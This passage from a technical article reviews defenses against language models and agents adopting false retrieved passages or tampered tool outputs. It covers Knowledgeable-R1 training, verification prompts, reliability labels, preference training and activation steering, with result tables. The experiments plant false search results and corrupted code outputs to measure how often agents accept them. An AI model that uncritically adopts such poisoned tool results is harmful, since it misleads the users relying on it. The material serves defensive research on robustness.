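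More recent training rewards the true answer whether the passage supports it or not. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model samples several answers to the same prompt, and training makes the better ones more likely. If a false passage misleads every attempt, they all receive the same score and the model learns nothing. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) addresses this with Knowledgeable-R1, which adds answers sampled without the passage to the comparison. An answer's *advantage*, which determines how much training raises or lowers its probability, is

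A = (R − mean of R) ÷ standard deviation of R

where R is the reward for a correct answer. Suppose four answers given with a false passage are all wrong (R = 0) and four given without it are all right (R = 1). The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the memory answers get an advantage of +1 and the others −1. Training then makes the memory answers more likely even when the passage is in the prompt. If the passage is true and memory is wrong, the signs reverse. The method also reduces the penalty for wrong memory answers, to as little as 1% of its normal size, so that training on true passages doesn't eliminate the fallback to memory.

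The table gives average accuracy, in percent, over three question sets for each kind of passage. Half of the training passages were false.

| Model and training | True passage | False passage |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, untrained | 68.8 | 10.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary reinforcement learning | 78.3 | 24.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Knowledgeable-R1 | 77.2 | 36.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 67.8 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary reinforcement learning | 80.1 | 38.8 |
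| Llama 3.1 8B, Knowledgeable-R1 | 78.0 | 47.0 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning and Knowledgeable-R1 both improved accuracy with true and false passages. Knowledgeable-R1 scored one or two points lower than ordinary reinforcement learning on true passages and 8 to 13 points higher on false ones. Some of the gain may come from learning more facts, because the trained Qwen model did better with false passages than the untrained one did with no passage (28.0%).

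Knowledgeable-R1 had mixed results on Qwen. On questions involving several conflicts, it raised accuracy from 46.5% to 79.6% when the model's memory was right and the passage was false, but lowered accuracy from 72.2% to 69.1% when memory was wrong and the passage was true. On single-fact questions, which are closer to a database lookup, it raised accuracy only from 62.5% to 66.0% in the first case and from 72.0% to 73.1% in the second.

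### Prompts and labels for agents

None of these tests involved an agent that calls its own tools. Yang and colleagues tried several remedies on the agents from their corruption experiments. They began with three instructions: check a result against prior knowledge and the task (*Compare*), run a different follow-up check if the result conflicts with that knowledge (*Verify*), and report the competing claims and explain the choice between them (*Disclose*).

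Each cell in the table gives two percentages, averaged over six models. The first is accuracy when tool results are correct, and the second is the rate at which models adopt plausible false ones.

| Tool | No instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 94.2 / 75.4 | 90.9 / 67.6 | 94.2 / 70.0 | 93.3 / 72.0 |
| Sub-agent | 68.1 / 39.0 | 63.7 / 29.3 | 69.9 / 35.2 | 66.4 / 38.0 |
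| Code executor | 99.8 / 40.2 | 100.0 / 31.2 | 99.9 / 30.4 | 99.9 / 38.6 |

Verify was the safest choice because it lowered adoption for every tool without a clear loss of accuracy. It may do better in practice, because follow-up calls to the same tool were also unreliable in these tests.

In web search, almost all of the accuracy loss under the Compare instruction came from Qwen3-30B, whose accuracy fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. The other five models lost almost none on average. In the runs with false results, Qwen3-30B received the planted value on 204 of 418 questions with the instruction and about 378 without it, so with the instruction it may often have answered without searching. Compare's benefit in search is also smaller than the table shows. On questions where a model received the planted value both with and without the instruction, adoption of that value fell by 5.3 points instead of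 7.8.

The adoption rate is a poor test of Disclose. An agent that reports the false value with a clear warning still counts as having adopted it, even though the warning leaves the user much better off.

The researchers also labeled the false search results and told the agents to consider the labels. Adoption was 70.3% with "Low" reliability, 74.9% with "High" and 75.4% with no label. Numerical labels had even less effect, with 71.5% adoption at a stated reliability of 0.10 and 73.7% at 0.95. Naming a source such as Wikipedia or Reddit lowered adoption by 3 to 4 points. Under Bayes' rule, the difference between 0.10 and 0.95 should usually be decisive. However, every result in a search had the same label, so the agents had no better-rated result to choose. The labels appeared only on false results, so the test doesn't show how often a "Low" label would make an agent discard a correct result.

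### Training and steering agents

Yang and colleagues then tried four training methods. The first had the model imitate successful runs in which the search results were all correct, and the second added examples of resisting false results. The third, preference training, showed the model pairs of responses to a false result and favored the one that resisted it. The fourth, reinforcement learning, rewarded correct answers whether the search results were true or false.

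The first row below gives accuracy with correct results and the adoption rate, in percent. The others give the change in each, in points.

| Training | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8 / 83.1 | 94.5 / 68.8 | 95.5 / 67.2 |
| Imitation, correct results only | −1.2 / −1.2 | −11.0 / +12.1 | −7.2 / −6.1 |
| Imitation, with resistance added | −2.2 / −4.5 | −8.9 / +9.7 | −3.6 / +4.4 |
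| Preference training | −1.7 / −4.8 | −0.7 / −1.4 | −0.2 / −1.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | −0.7 / −2.5 | +0.2 / +2.4 | 0.0 / +0.8 |

Only preference training lowered adoption in all three models, and the decrease was clearly larger than chance only for Qwen. The experiments were small. The second imitation recipe used 258 runs, and Qwen generated all of them, which may be why imitation harmed the other two models more. Another method, in which a smaller Gemma model learned from a teacher model, did not reduce adoption, and it lowered accuracy with correct results from 93.1% to between 58.6% and 73.0%.

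Reinforcement learning may have failed because of the problem Knowledgeable-R1 tries to address. The model sampled four answers per prompt, all with the search result in its context. If each answer independently has an 83% chance of adopting a false value, all four will be wrong on about 48% of prompts, and the model will learn nothing from those prompts. Neither study tested Knowledgeable-R1 on agents.

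The models' activations contain a much clearer signal. Among code outputs that the models accepted, classifiers using these activations separated false outputs from correct ones with scores of 0.993 to 1.000, where 0.5 is chance. But the researchers trained and tested the classifiers on the same kinds of tampering, including reversed signs and very large errors, in arithmetic that the models could mostly do without the tool. The result may not carry over to an outdated return period.

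To use such a signal, the team subtracted the average activations after correct outputs from the average after false ones. They then added a multiple of this difference to the model's activations while it generated its answer, a technique called steering. The table shows the results, in percent, on 100 problems per model.

| Model and strength | Correct with a working tool | Adopted the false output | Correct despite the false output |
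|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, 0 | 100 | 58 | 23 |
| Qwen3-30B, +0.25 | 100 | 45 | 29 |
| Qwen3-30B, +1 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, 0 | 100 | 46 | 28 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, +0.25 | 99 | 42 | 29 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, +1 | 87 | 31 | 27 |
| Gemma-4-31B, 0 | 100 | 28 | 17 |
| Gemma-4-31B, +0.25 | 99 | 25 | 7 |
| Gemma-4-31B, +1 | 24 | 23 | 10 |

Mild steering helped Qwen a little. Full-strength steering cut its adoption rate to 3%, but Qwen was then almost never right, even when the tool worked. Gemma did best when steered in the opposite direction, at −0.5, where it was correct despite the false output 36% of the time, up from 17%. Steering a model along a direction that identifies false outputs therefore doesn't necessarily make the model reject them.

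### What each method requires

| Method | Requirements | Error it mainly reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Context-aware decoding | Logits | Discarding correct results |
| Conflict detection first | Logits, attention and labeled conflicts | Discarding correct results |
| Intent-Guided Decoding | Logits and the user's purpose | Either, depending on the purpose |
| Training with altered passages | Weights | Discarding correct results |
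| Knowledgeable-R1 | Weights and questions with known answers | Adopting false results |
| Compare and Disclose prompts | Control of the prompt | Adopting false results |
| Verify prompt | Control of the prompt and, ideally, a second source | Adopting false results |
| Reliability labels | A change to the tool and an estimate of its reliability | Adopting false results |
| Steering | Activations | Adopting false results, in some models |

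Some remedies from earlier sections need similar access to the model. JUICE needs access to its attention heads, and ATTC needs its token probabilities. Developers who use a closed model through an API usually don't have that access. They can still change the prompt or the tool, as in the street check, or consult a second source, such as the screenshot in the consistency gate.

Suppose the agent in the opening example settles each of the 100 conflicts by checking a second source that is right 90% of the time, independently of the tool and the prior. It would get 90 answers right, compared with 84 for the selective agent. If the second source only copied the tool's data, the agent would be back to 80 right answers.
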